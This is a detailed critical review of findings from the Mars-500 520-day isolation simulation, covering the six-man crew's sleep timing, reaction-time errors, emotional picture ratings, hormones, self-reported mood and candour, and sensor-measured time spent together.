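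The schedule called for blue light from about 8:00 to 19:00 every day. The men also wore red glasses, as ESA's *Mars500 video diary 14* (2011) describes. A second aim was to prepare their eyes for real daylight at the end of the mission, according to ESA's *Blue light during Mars500* (2011).

The blue light did not bring crewmember b, the man who most needed the correction, back to a 24-hour day. His cycle was still close to 25 hours in the last 30 days of the mission. His case is a better test of the light than Basner and colleagues' finding that the men slept and woke much as they had in the previous 60 days. That finding is weak evidence about the body clock because it compares averages, and light could move a man's sleep back into the night without changing how long he slept.

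Blue light could still work. The men may not have followed the schedule closely, and b will have slept through many of the blue hours. ESA's protocol also provided for several separate two-week periods of blue light. If the men did alternate between blue and ordinary light, comparing whole 60-day blocks would dilute any effect. Basner and colleagues left ESA's investigators to report the results of the blue-light experiment, and Zivi and colleagues include no such report in their list of studies of simulated Mars missions.

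Wolf and others also tested the idea at Concordia, an Antarctic station where the crew has no sunlight in winter. Najjar, Wolf and colleagues (2014) reported in *Chronic Artificial Blue-Enriched White Light Is an Effective Countermeasure to Delayed Circadian Phase* that white light with extra blue helped counter a late-running body clock. They had expected that 100 to 300 lux of ordinary fluorescent light in the daytime would not be enough to keep all ten crew members on a 24-hour day. The Mars-500 crew mostly had less light than that.

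### Sleep in other isolated crews

Later bedtimes are common in other isolated groups, but longer sleep is a less consistent finding. Crews that wintered at the German Neumayer station in Antarctica from 2008 to 2014 went to sleep later in the dark months and slept less and less as the year went on, according to Zivi and colleagues. At the Chinese Zhongshan station, people also fell asleep later in midwinter, but their total sleep did not change significantly. The longer sleep in Mars-500 may therefore be due more to the crew's light workload and ample free time than to isolation itself.

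A year-long Mars simulation in Hawaii found a similar mismatch between how crew members slept and how they felt about their sleep. Of the four crew members studied, out of six, the one who slept least was more satisfied with his sleep than the others. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is another reason not to rely on ratings alone.

In *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation*, Glos, Salanitro and colleagues (2026) examined how sleep related to the state of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. They studied three men and three women for eight nights each in SIRIUS-19, a later isolation study run with IBMP. Eight nights are too few to reveal a drift like b's, which researchers could follow only because he wore a sensor day and night for seventeen months.

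## What the tests showed about cognition and judgement

Five of the six men stayed alert throughout the mission, and the crew reacted faster on average in the second half. Crewmember f, who slept least, made most of the errors. There is much less evidence on other mental abilities. It comes from a study of how the men rated pleasant and unpleasant pictures, short tests of memory and arithmetic, and recordings of brain activity.

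### Attention over 74 weeks

The PVT-B, the weekly reaction-time test, gives the fullest record, as the crew completed all 888 tests. Basner and colleagues found that the crew responded faster and had fewer lapses in the second half of the mission (P < 0.0001 for both). False starts were more common in the third quarter than in the first, largely because of crewmember f.

The table gives the average number of errors per test, counting lapses and false starts together.

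| Crewmember | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Total errors, 148 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 69 |
| b | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 54 |
| c | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 96 |
| d | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 119 |
| e | 1.17 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 198 |
| f | 4.78 | 6.11 | 6.39 | 5.03 | 828 |

Crewmember f made 61 per cent of all the errors. According to Basner and colleagues, he had 64 per cent of the lapses and 48 per cent of the false starts. A test contains roughly 40 to 50 signals, so he made about one error for every eight signals. The other five men averaged less than one error per test.

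One man, f, made most of the errors, so the crew's total is a poor guide to how the other five did. The total fell only from 697 in the first half of the mission to 667 in the second. The other five men's errors fell from 293 to 243, while f's rose from 404 to 424.

Basner and colleagues thought that the crew's longer sleep had probably made the men quicker. The timing fits, and practice has little effect on the scores. The men could also have got faster times by pressing the key more eagerly, which also causes more false starts. But the extra false starts came mostly from crew member f, so this would explain little of the others' faster times.

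If sleep caused the improvement, the men who gained the most sleep should have improved the most. The paper gives response speed only as a crew average, so each man's errors have to serve as a rough check, and they are inconclusive. Of the three men who gained about an hour of sleep, crew member e made fewer errors at the end than at the start, while a and b made slightly more. But a and b made so few errors throughout that the change means little.

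### Was crewmember f short of sleep?

Basner and colleagues attributed crewmember f's errors to chronic sleep loss. In the laboratory studies they cite, people who slept six hours or less night after night made more and more errors on attention tests. Crewmember f, who had insomnia, may well have slept that little.

The videos filmed during the tests support this explanation. Human raters and face-recognition software found signs of sleepiness in 51 of the 888 recordings. Of these, 39 showed f, 10 showed e and two showed any of the other four men. Crewmember f also reported difficulty with the test after 38 of his 148 attempts (26 per cent), compared with an average of 1.6 per cent for the other men.

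The hours of sleep match the error counts less closely. Crewmember f made the most errors in the third quarter, when he slept least. But in the first quarter, e slept less than f (6.61 hours against 6.80) and made only one-fourth as many errors. The sensor may have overestimated f's sleep by more than e's. Basner and colleagues also point out that people differ in how well they cope with lost sleep.

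Alternatively, f may have been a slow responder. A man whose usual reaction time is close to the 355-millisecond limit will lapse often even when he is rested. Scores from before the mission would have settled this, but the American team had none. I expect sleepiness explains most of the lapses, because slowness alone would not explain why he looked drowsy or pressed the key before the counter appeared.

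Crewmember e's results are another reason not to predict attention from hours of sleep alone. His errors nearly doubled in the second quarter, although he slept 26 minutes a day longer than in the first. His errors then fell. The crew as a whole rated itself most tired in the second quarter.

There is better evidence that a single night of poor sleep impairs cognition. Zivi and colleagues report that in the 105-day pilot study, crewmembers and mission controllers slept too little on the days of their night shifts, and their cognitive performance suffered.

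### What a reaction-time test leaves out

PVT-B scores predict how well people do at a simulated luggage-screening task, which also depends on watching a screen without losing attention. A man who does badly on the PVT-B might miss a warning light or make a mistake while docking a spacecraft. Basner and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover every mental ability impaired by lack of sleep.

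A bad score on the PVT-B is more informative about a man's thinking in general than a good one. Somebody too sleepy to press a key on time will probably struggle with a difficult argument as well. But a man can press the key promptly every week for seventeen months while his planning gets worse or he runs out of new ideas, and the test would not detect either change.

### Unpleasant pictures, rated less unpleasant

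Wang, Jing and colleagues (2014), in *During the Long Way to Mars*, studied one kind of judgement by having the men rate photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection for which researchers have typical ratings. The pleasant pictures showed things like babies and families, the unpleasant ones snakes, bleeding and catastrophes, and the neutral ones household objects and expressionless faces.

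The men did the picture-rating task eight times, on days 64, 119, 166, 241, 305, 366, 421 and 512. In each session they saw 50 pictures for six seconds each and rated them from 1 to 9 for how pleasant they were (valence) and how calm or excited they made the viewer feel (arousal). The same 15 pictures appeared in every session, five pleasant, five unpleasant and five neutral. The other 35 were new each time, with seven pleasant, seven unpleasant and 21 neutral.

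The men normally rated pleasant new pictures significantly higher than unpleasant ones, but on days 366 and 421 the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.052). Wang and colleagues concluded that the men had begun to rate unpleasant pictures more favourably. They found this in every man except the one they call E. Their paper does not link its letters A to F to the letters a to f in the American papers, so E may not be crewmember e.

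The fifteen repeated pictures showed no such change. Arousal ratings stayed stable for both sets.

The first author, Yue Wang, was one of the six crewmembers. He supplied a sixth of the study's ratings and also worked on the analysis, and the team used the log he kept during the mission as additional evidence. This does not invalidate the results, but it would have been better if someone outside the crew had led the interpretation. All six men had also learned about the content of the study before the isolation.

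### How strong is the picture result?

The evidence that the men's ratings of unpleasant pictures changed is weak. The overall analysis found that ratings of the three types of picture changed differently over time (p = 0.017), so there was probably some shift. But when the team compared the unpleasant ratings between sessions, no session differed significantly from any other, not even day 421, when the average was highest. The claim rests on two sessions in which the difference between pleasant and unpleasant ratings just missed the 0.05 threshold for significance. A p-value of 0.052 is practically the same result as one slightly below 0.05.

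The gap was significant again on day 512. If the effect had grown steadily with time in isolation, as the team's conclusion suggests, it should have been largest then.

I think the biggest problem is that the new pictures differed from session to session. Each session had only seven new unpleasant pictures, and some pictures in the collection are much more unpleasant than others. Based on the spread of the typical ratings, the average for seven random pictures would vary by about 0.3 points between sessions even if the viewers did not change. The p-values are so close to the threshold that a slightly milder set on days 366 and 421 might be enough to produce the result. The agreement between five men does not rule this out, because men who saw the same mild pictures would all rate them higher. Ratings of the repeated pictures, which avoid this problem, did not change.

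### Defence, habituation or a different use of the scale

Wang and colleagues interpreted the ratings as a defensive response. They thought the men were under growing stress and played down what they saw because they were reluctant to face anything that might make them feel worse. A higher rating for an unpleasant picture would then suggest that a man was doing badly. They noted that ratings of unpleasant pictures rose with a man's total score for disturbed mood (a correlation of 0.47 for the new pictures).

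The ratings count against the obvious alternative explanation, habituation, in which people may stop minding pictures of snakes and accidents after seeing enough of them. Habituation should have affected the repeated pictures most and made the unpleasant pictures less arousing, but neither happened. The men could have remembered their ratings of the repeated pictures and given the same answers again. That would hide some habituation, but it would hide a defensive response equally well.

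Lack of sleep does not explain the ratings either. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who had missed a night's sleep rated neutral pictures more negatively, so tiredness should have pushed the ratings the other way.

The men may instead have used the scale differently. Ratings of pleasant and neutral pictures did not rise, so the men were not simply rating everything higher, but they may have drifted towards the middle. Men with worse mood scores rated unpleasant pictures higher and pleasant pictures lower, and the correlation for pleasant pictures was stronger (−0.67). A man might answer this way because his feelings had become flatter, or because he was bored with the test and clicked somewhere near 5. The team reports that some of the men felt low after more than an hour of monotonous questionnaires.

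We cannot tell which from the correlations. The team calls some correlations as weak as 0.27 significant. That would be impossible with only six or eight observations, so the team must have pooled ratings from all the men and sessions. Pooled correlations mix changes within each man with lasting differences between men, so these may only mean that the gloomier men stayed closer to the middle of the scale throughout.

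The defensive explanation is possible, but the data give little reason to prefer it to blunted feelings or boredom. If the men's emotional judgements did change, this would matter for a group that had to weigh harms and benefits for other people. Finding out whether they changed would take a larger study, with a baseline from before the isolation and pictures matched across sessions.

### Hormones in the blood

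Wang and colleagues also measured four hormones a week before the isolation, eight times during it and a week after it, using blood taken before breakfast. Three of the hormones changed significantly over the mission.

| | 7 days before | Day 168 | Day 249 | Day 300 | Day 510 | 7 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin (ng/ml) | 239 | 201 | 427 | 379 | 298 | 324 |
| Norepinephrine (pg/ml) | 413 | 506 | 782 | 873 | 624 | 623 |
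| Cortisol (µg/dl) | 18.4 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 15.8 |

Serotonin more than doubled between days 168 and 249, and norepinephrine, which the body releases under stress, rose by more than half. Day 249 fell in the busy period around the simulated landing on Mars, and the team thinks the men's bodies were responding to the new demands. Both hormones were still well above their starting levels a week after the men came out. Cortisol, another stress hormone, fluctuated and peaked on day 510, shortly before the end. The fourth hormone, dopamine, fell around day 249, but its change over the mission was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

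These changes are much larger than the changes in the picture ratings, but they are weak evidence of how the men thought. Serotonin in the blood comes mainly from the gut and does not pass into the brain. The laboratory had only enough plasma to test each sample once, so it could not catch errors by repeating the measurement. Cortisol also varies greatly over the day, and the crew took blood between 7:00 and 8:00. Crewmember b's days lasted nearly 25 hours, so his samples could have come from almost any point in his sleep cycle.

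Serotonin had peaked by day 249 and norepinephrine by day 300, before the ratings changed on days 366 and 421. Ratings of new unpleasant pictures correlated only weakly with either hormone (0.33 for serotonin and 0.27 for norepinephrine).

### Memory, arithmetic and practical skills

The men also took WinSCAT, a computerised set of short tests for spaceflight. It is broader than the PVT-B, covering attention, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), spatial tasks, reaction time and mathematics. *Neurocognitive performance during Mars500 simulation* (De la Torre, Mestre and Guil, 2012) compared scores from the flight out, the time in orbit around Mars and the flight home. It found that scores varied between the men and within the same man over the months, but its summary does not describe any general decline or improvement.

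The later journal article, *Neurocognitive performance using the Windows spaceflight cognitive assessment tool (WinSCAT)* (De la Torre, Mestre Navas and Guil Bozal, 2014), covers only the first eight months of the mission, up to about the time the crew reached Mars. It compares the men by age and by language (Russian or other) and reports that the tests could detect differences in speed and accuracy. With three men in each language group, one unusual man could produce such a difference. The article also doesn't show whether working memory held up during the long flight home.

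LODGEAD, a Dutch-led project, studied whether loneliness and stress impaired the men's thinking. According to ESA, the men regularly filled in questionnaires, recorded their voices and did simple cognitive tasks on a notebook computer. Van Baarsen, Ferlazzo and colleagues presented the results at a space congress in 2012, in a talk titled *Emotional and cognitive adaptation during 520 days of isolation*. The design was a sensible way to link a man's feelings to his performance, but simple tasks, such as reaction-time tests, could reveal only fairly basic problems.

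Other studies dealt with skills a Mars crew would need, such as docking a spacecraft by hand. ESA describes a computer course that teaches this, meant for a crew whose two pilots have fallen ill. The trainee has to control movement in three directions and rotation around three axes at once, which demands good spatial judgement. DLR reports that the program passed its test in the 105-day study, where researchers compared it with the Russian docking trainer. That test evaluated the software and did not measure how well the men kept the skill over 520 days.

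Cosmonauts have also practised simulated docking in orbit. In *Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment*, Johannes, Salnitski and Dudukin found that cosmonauts did better on the International Space Station than on Mir, and that the effect of the mission phase differed between the two stations. Docking performance therefore depends on more than how long someone has been away.

In another European study, researchers gave all six men emergency medical training at the start and refresher courses at different times, and set out to measure how much they retained. This comes closer to testing a lasting mental ability than a reaction-time test does, because a man has to remember and apply what he learned months earlier. It does not test whether he can reach new conclusions.

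### Quieter brains, unchanged scores

*The impact of long-term confinement and exercise* (2015) reports on brain activity in the same six men. The researchers recorded it every two weeks with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG), before and after moderate exercise. They also measured cortisol in saliva every 60 days. During the isolation, cortisol rose and alpha waves, which are strongest when people are awake but relaxed, weakened. So did the faster beta waves, which accompany active thought. Exercise raised brain activity again, at least for a while.

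The researchers concluded that isolation was a chronic stressor that could impair performance. Popular Science's *This Is What Traveling To Mars Does To Your Brain* reported that both measures returned to normal as soon as confinement ended. The recovery in brain activity is reassuring, but the blood samples suggest that other stress-related hormones took longer to return to normal.

Weaker brain waves do not necessarily mean worse thinking, and the study's summary gives no test scores connecting the two. The crew's reactions on the PVT-B became faster over the same months, which is some evidence against a decline.

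A study at Concordia, a station in Antarctica, makes it even less likely that falling brain activity is a sign of trouble. For *Exercise in Isolation*, researchers followed eight men through about eight months of winter, with brain recordings, mood questionnaires and cognitive tests every six weeks. Brain activity fell in the men who exercised regularly, and their mood stayed steady. In the inactive men, brain activity rose and remained high, and their mood got worse. Cognitive performance did not change in either group.

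*Exercise as a countermeasure to psycho-physiological deconditioning during long-term confinement* (2010) reports that in the 105-day pilot study, brain activity and mood fell together for the first eleven weeks and were back at their starting levels in the last week. The men were still inside then, so release cannot have caused the recovery. Looking forward to going home may have caused it, just as it seems to have made the 520-day crew more active in its last 20 days.

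### Results from later missions

Later studies also found stable test scores. *Neuropsychological effects of isolation and physical exercise* reports on three women and three men who spent 120 days in isolation. Their cortisol rose and their brain activity fell, as in Mars-500, but their cognitive performance and mood did not change, whichever running programme they followed.

*Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions*, published in 2024, summarises earlier ground-based research. Studies of several long European, Russian and Antarctic missions found no change in the group's average performance. Some individuals got worse at attention, memory or spatial tasks, particularly those with depressive symptoms, high stress or too little sleep. Mars-500 fits that pattern, with crew member f as the clearest case, but it may well be one of the studies the pattern is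 based on.

However, averages from six or eight people are not very reassuring. A study this small can easily miss a moderate decline. The average may also hardly change if one person in six becomes much worse while the others improve slightly, which would still be a problem on a real mission if that person was at the controls.

Two papers from 2025 describe a similar situation in orbit. According to *Changes of EEG beta band power and functional connectivity during spaceflight*, researchers have not documented severe impairments in astronauts, but astronauts report temporary disorientation, disturbed sleep and reduced performance. The paper describes the usual test batteries as limited and proposes adding brain recordings. *Brain power comparison between microgravity and head-down tilt bed rest* reports that more than half of astronauts may show physical changes in the brain after six months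 on the space station. Mars-500 cannot show whether such changes would eventually affect thinking on a real flight.

### Reasoning over months

The tests in these studies took minutes, but serious deliberation can take months. It requires keeping track of a long argument, noticing mistakes in earlier steps, coming up with original ideas, and giving up a conclusion defended for weeks if the evidence no longer supports it. The PVT-B and the picture ratings measure none of these abilities, and WinSCAT covers only some of the basic skills behind them.

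ESA's list of European experiments contains no test of planning, originality or extended reasoning. One protocol covered group decision making and another covered the men's personal values. The list doesn't include the Russian experiments, some of which may have come closer to testing these abilities.

There is some indirect evidence that the men could still plan. They ran experiments for seventeen months, carried out the landing and organised their own work for a week in April. A crew that could no longer think clearly would have struggled to do this. But the work was mostly familiar and mission control had prepared much of it, so the men could have become moderately less original, or more reluctant to change their minds, without this showing in their work.

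A bed-rest study suggests that test scores might miss a loss of flexibility. *Decision making after 50 days of simulated weightlessness* used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and have to learn which ones pay off in the long run. People tested before bed rest gradually switched between decks less often. People tested during bed rest did not adapt in this way, yet the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. This suggests that researchers should look at how people reach their decisions as well as how well they score, though the result may not carry over to Mars-500, because lying in bed for seven weeks is very different from living in the habitat.

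Reasoning is also harder to test repeatedly than alertness, because a puzzle is no longer a fresh test once a man has solved it. Researchers would need many problems of equal difficulty and, ideally, a similar group outside to work on the same ones. They could also ask the crew to write about difficult questions at the start and end of a mission, and have judges assess the answers without knowing when they were written.

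## Mood, distress and the candour of self-reports

The crew reported hardly any distress in seventeen months of weekly questionnaires. Their average depression score was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, and over nine-tenths of that came from one man, crewmember e. But e had shown the least tendency to flatter himself on a test before the mission, so others may have been unhappy too without reporting it.

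### What the men reported

The men completed the Beck Depression Inventory without its question on suicidal thoughts, rating each of the other 20 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 60. *Effort-Reward-Imbalance, Burnout, and Depression Among Psychiatrists 2006 and 2016*, a survey that used the full version, gives the usual cut-offs: up to 13 for minimal or no depression, 14 to 19 for mild, 20 to 28 for moderate and 29 or more for severe. Omitting the question made the Mars-500 men slightly less likely to reach a cut-off and meant that the form could not detect suicidal thoughts, the most dangerous symptom.

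The Profile of Mood States measures tension, depression, anger, fatigue, confusion and vigour. The total score for mood disturbance is the sum of the first five minus vigour. Basner and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most extreme answer possible.

| Crew average (0–100) | Whole mission | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
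| Depression (Beck) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Total mood disturbance | 10.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Confusion | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Vigour | 48.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Unhappiness | 19.8 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Feeling sick | 11.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Stress | 14.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 14.9 |

The last three rows come from the lines on which the men marked how they felt. The paper's text gives 3.1 and 2.8 as the depression scores for the two halves of the mission, but in its table these are the scores for the third and fourth quarters. The halves averaged about 1.5 and 3.0. The table also shows tension jumping to 4.6 in the second quarter, almost certainly a misprint, because the entry repeats the one for confusion and does not fit the mission average of 1.8.

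Even the mood disturbance score of 10.4 overstates how bad the men felt, because low vigour raises the score. A man with no unpleasant feelings but no vigour would score 16, and about four-fifths of the crew's total came from middling vigour. Depression, confusion and feelings of sickness were all higher in the second half of the mission (P < 0.0001 for each) but remained very low.

### Crewmember e's record

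Crewmember e reported some symptom of depression in 93 per cent of weeks. His score reached the range for mild depression in 7 of the 74 weeks and for moderate depression in one. His average was about 7 points out of 60, roughly half the threshold for mild depression. The scores come from a screening questionnaire and are not a diagnosis. In most weeks, his score alone would not have alarmed a doctor.

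His most frequent symptoms were changes in sleep, a feeling of being punished, tiredness, guilt and loss of pleasure. Basner and colleagues point out that 58 per cent of the symptoms he reported were somatic, such as tiredness and poor appetite, and 42 per cent were affective, such as guilt and self-dislike. But only seven of the 20 questions were affective, so he reported those symptoms slightly more often than their number would suggest, which physical discomfort alone would not explain.

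His answers on the other questionnaires were consistent with this. He had the crew's highest scores for tension, anger, fatigue and total mood disturbance, and the lowest for vigour, at 22.0. He rated his unhappiness at 49.8, about the middle of the scale.

Crewmembers a, b and c reported no symptoms in 74 weeks. Each answered 1,480 questions about sadness, sleep, appetite, irritability and the like, and chose zero every time. Crewmembers d and f reported very few symptoms.

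### Was he unhappier or more candid?

*The Social Desirability Scale-17 (SDS-17)* (Stöber, 2001) describes the social desirability scale that the men filled in before the mission. The scale has 16 true-or-false statements, such as "I always eat a healthy diet" and "I sometimes litter". Hardly anyone can truthfully give the virtuous answer to all of them, so a person who often gives it is probably describing themselves too favourably. The scale once had a 17th statement, about illegal drugs, but Stöber dropped it because it did not work among students from the former East Germany, few of whom had ever had access to such drugs.

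| Crewmember | Social desirability (of 16) | Depression | Unhappiness | Stress | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| b | 11 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 12.2 |
| c | 9 | 0 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 41.8 |
| d | 9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| e | 4 | 12.1 | 49.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| f | 13 | 0.5 | 35.1 | 31.5 | 42.3 |

Basner and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether e was the only man who had symptoms of depression, or whether others, especially a and f, also had them but did not report them.

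In a German community sample reported by Stöber, people in their twenties averaged 9.3 and people in their thirties 10.1, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The Mars-500 crew averaged 9.8, so as a group the men were no more inclined to flatter themselves than other people their age. Crewmember e was unusually frank, while c and d were about as frank as most people. Crewmembers a and f scored about as high as students whom Stöber had asked to imagine applying for an important job. Those students averaged 12.9, up from 7.2 under normal instructions.

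A man with a high score was not necessarily hiding anything. In Stöber's studies, high scorers also tended to describe themselves as more agreeable and conscientious, and some may simply have been more considerate people. This could well apply to the crew, since the selectors wanted good team workers. Tran, Stieger and Voracek, in *Psychometric analysis of Stöber's social desirability scale (SDS-17)*, also found higher scores among Austrians than among North Americans. In a crew from several countries who answered in two languages, a difference of two or three points may therefore mean nothing. The nine-point difference between e and either a or f is harder to dismiss, even though each man took the test only once.

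It is much less certain that the scale can identify people who conceal distress. If it could, high scorers should report less neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. Stöber found almost no relationship between the two among students (correlations of −0.09 and −0.14). But when students imagined applying for a job, the neuroticism they reported fell from 5.0 to 2.1 out of 12. Whether people admit to distress may therefore depend more on what they stand to lose than on how they usually describe themselves.

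According to *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration*, a review of research on emotion in space, fear of losing flight status is one reason why astronauts may not report psychological symptoms. Some of the Mars-500 men worked in space programmes and may have had similar worries, although the American team published nothing under their names.

Some psychologists use scales of this kind to distinguish people who really are calm from "repressors", who report little anxiety but score high on social desirability. By that rule, a and b look like repressors. The rule is crude, though, and the comparison isn't informative without a crew member who had both few symptoms and a low score for social desirability. The only very frank man was also the only one with a substantial depression score.

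### Checking the answers against the instruments

The wrist sensors and the PVT-B did not depend on what the men chose to admit. Their measurements set e apart to some extent, which they should not do if he differed from the others only in candour. The test videos and error counts that Basner and colleagues published show him sleepier and less accurate than a, b, c or d, so his complaints of tiredness evidently had some basis.

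His errors are poor evidence that he was depressed, however, because they were most frequent in the second quarter and least frequent in the fourth, whereas his depression score was higher in the second half of the mission. Judging by the crew averages, his score roughly doubled, from about 5 points out of 60 to about 10. That increase is the best evidence that his distress was real. A lasting habit of candour could explain why he always reported more distress than the others, but not why his score rose. He may have become franker with time, but more likely he felt worse.

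Crewmember f's reports are the best test of whether the others held back. He had one of the two highest scores for social desirability, yet he readily reported stress, tiredness and poor sleep on the marked lines. The wrist sensor confirmed that he slept little. On the depression questionnaire, which also covers tiredness and changes in sleep, he averaged only 0.5 out of 100. If he had marked those two symptoms at the mildest level every week, his average would have been 3.3.

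The same thing happened with men who scored lower for social desirability. Crewmember c's ratings of his own tiredness were higher than e's, but he never reported tiredness as a symptom of depression. Crewmember b scored almost as high as e for confusion (13.2 against 13.8), but never reported indecision or trouble concentrating.

Men who scored zero were not necessarily hiding symptoms. The Beck questionnaire asks about changes from what is usual, and after several months a man may regard tiredness or irregular sleep as usual. Crewmember b, for example, did not consider his late nights unusual. A man might also mark a line to show that he is tired but choose zero on a list of symptoms because he does not think he is ill. Whatever the reason, a score of zero did not mean that a man had no complaints, and the questionnaire probably missed mild symptoms in at least c and f.

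The measurements give no such reason to doubt crewmember a. His stress ratings averaged 0.0 over 148 sessions. That seems implausibly low, but he also slept longer than anyone else and made few errors, so he may have been as content as he claimed.

A better test would compare each man with himself from week to week. The American team had questionnaires, movement data and reaction times for every man in every week, but published mainly averages by man and by quarter. If e slept worse or moved less in the weeks when he reported more symptoms, that would support his answers. If another man had equally bad weeks by these measures and reported nothing, he was probably holding back. This comparison would do little to test reports of guilt or a sense of being punished, which a wrist sensor can't detect. Stöber recommended comparing people's answers with ratings by friends or spouses, and the men's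 crewmates could have supplied such ratings in Mars-500.

### Did mood dip after the midpoint?

Researchers who study polar and space crews often expect the third quarter of a mission to be the hardest. The theory, as described in *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions*, is that the novelty has worn off by then and the end is still far away, and that people recover in the last quarter once the end is in sight. But *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017), a meta-analysis covering 1,826 people, calls support for the theory equivocal, and *Human social isolation and stress*, a later review, calls the effect still controversial.

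Two teams studied the same six men in Mars-500, using two versions of the same mood questionnaire, and disagreed about whether there was a third-quarter effect. Basner and colleagues found none in any of their measures. Wang and colleagues concluded that the crew had gone through stages of adaptation similar to that effect.

Basner and colleagues' averages support their conclusion. Depression rose in the third quarter, mostly because of crew member e, but it did not clearly fall in the fourth. Confusion kept rising until the end. Vigour was lowest in the second quarter.

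Wang and colleagues had the men complete a mood questionnaire on eight days, two in each quarter, which gave 48 forms against the American team's 444. Total mood disturbance did not change significantly. Vigour changed significantly overall (p = 0.041), but no two days differed significantly when compared directly. Both scores reached their extremes on day 366, in the third quarter.

The team placed the peak of the changes in the third quarter or near the beginning of the fourth. Three of the eight days fit that description, so if the crew's mood had only fluctuated at random, the worst day would still have fallen in that period about three times in eight. The team also had only 12 forms from the third quarter, so a bad night or a quarrel just before one session could have been mistaken for a much longer bad period. Basner and colleagues had about 110 forms from each quarter, so a single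 bad week would hardly have affected their averages.

Wang and colleagues describe a hard period after the Mars landing, lasting four to five months, from about day 273 to day 400 or a little later. A dip of that length should have shown up in the American team's average for the third quarter, which ran from day 261 to day 390, so the tendency of long averages to hide short dips does not explain the disagreement.

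One unusual man also affects the results of the two statistical methods differently. Wang and colleagues tested whether the men changed together, and with a crew of six, only a large, shared change is likely to reach significance. Basner and colleagues gave each man his own baseline and then pooled the weekly forms, so a lasting change in one man can appear as a change in the whole crew. This is how the rise in depression became so highly significant. A dip that all six shared should have shown up in the weekly averages, but Wang and colleagues' test could easily have missed a small one.

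The case for a dip therefore rests mainly on other evidence. Wang and colleagues used blood hormones, interviews held a week after the mission and the first author's log. The hormones give little support for a dip, because serotonin and norepinephrine peaked well before the worst mood scores. The interviews and log describe two or three months of enthusiasm, then a low period that lifted as the landing approached. After the landing came a longer low period of monotony and depression. The men's spirits improved when two or three months remained.

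The first low period matches the drop in vigour that Basner and colleagues recorded in the second quarter. The second hardly appears in the weekly questionnaires, except in e's depression scores. The men may have remembered those months as worse than they were, or they may have played down their feelings at the time. Wang and colleagues did not say which men gave the account, so it could also reflect mainly the experience of the unhappy men.

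*What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a review of simulated missions and similar settings, found that three of seven teams reported more negative feelings in the third quarter. The two teams followed for more than a year both reported more disturbed mood about one year in. But one of those two teams is probably the Mars-500 crew, because the review cites Wang and colleagues and day 366 is almost exactly one year.

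## Contact, withdrawal and values within the crew

The six men spent a little less time together as the mission went on, and mostly met in pairs. When the American team asked afterwards whom each man had talked to most, the answers centred on crewmembers c and d. One man mentioned f, and nobody mentioned a. On a monthly questionnaire about values, the men came to put less weight on the welfare of the people around them and more on their own independence.

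### A sensor in every pocket

In *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, Bernd Johannes of DLR and colleagues tried to measure closeness without asking the men. Every Tuesday and Friday from day 15, each man carried a 70-gram radio sensor, usually in his trouser pocket. Six more sensors were fixed in the main rooms. Every five seconds, each sensor broadcast its identity and recorded which others were within range, up to five metres away. The team added up the five-second intervals in which two men were within range of each other to get the time they had spent together.

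The sensors were good at detecting who was where. The two sensors in a pair agreed 91.0 per cent of the time. When the team compared the room sensors with surveillance video on day 475, the sensors had detected the right man in 261 of 272 cases. The team got data from 130 of the 132 planned days, but only 89 days were complete, mainly because the sensors had not been charged for long enough.

The team's measure of closeness goes back to Moreno's sociogram, a diagram of who in a group chooses whom as a companion. Moreno measured cohesion as the share of all possible pairs who chose each other. Johannes and colleagues replaced choices with time and called the result the Crew Relation Time Index (CRTI):

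CRTI = Σ t_XY / (T × N(N − 1)/2)

Here t_XY is the time that crewmembers X and Y spent together, T is the total recording time and N is the number of men. Six men form 15 pairs, so the team added up the time for all 15 pairs and divided it by 15T. The index is 1 if all six men stay together the whole time and 0 if none of them meet. If two men spend the whole time together while the other four each stay alone, it is 1/15, or about 0.07.

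An hour with all six men present therefore adds as much to the index as 15 hours that two men spend alone together. The index also cannot reveal a clique, because three men who are always together and three separate pairs both score 3/15.

Alexej Sitev, the crew's commander, co-wrote the paper. As in the study of picture ratings, a participant helped to interpret data he had partly supplied. This matters less with radio sensors than with ratings, since he could hardly have influenced what the sensors recorded. But he had a personal interest in how the paper described his crew's cohesion.

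### Less time together

The index fell over the mission (p = 0.001), but it swung widely from day to day, and the trend accounted for only 14.1 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.141). The slope in the paper, −0.376, is standardised and equals the correlation between the index and the mission day. It measures how consistently the index fell but not how many minutes of company the men lost.

Most contact was between two men at a time. Some pairs recurred, though none was constant. Groups of three or four were much rarer and occurred mainly in the first half of the mission. Their decline would have lowered the index, since a group of four contains six pairs.

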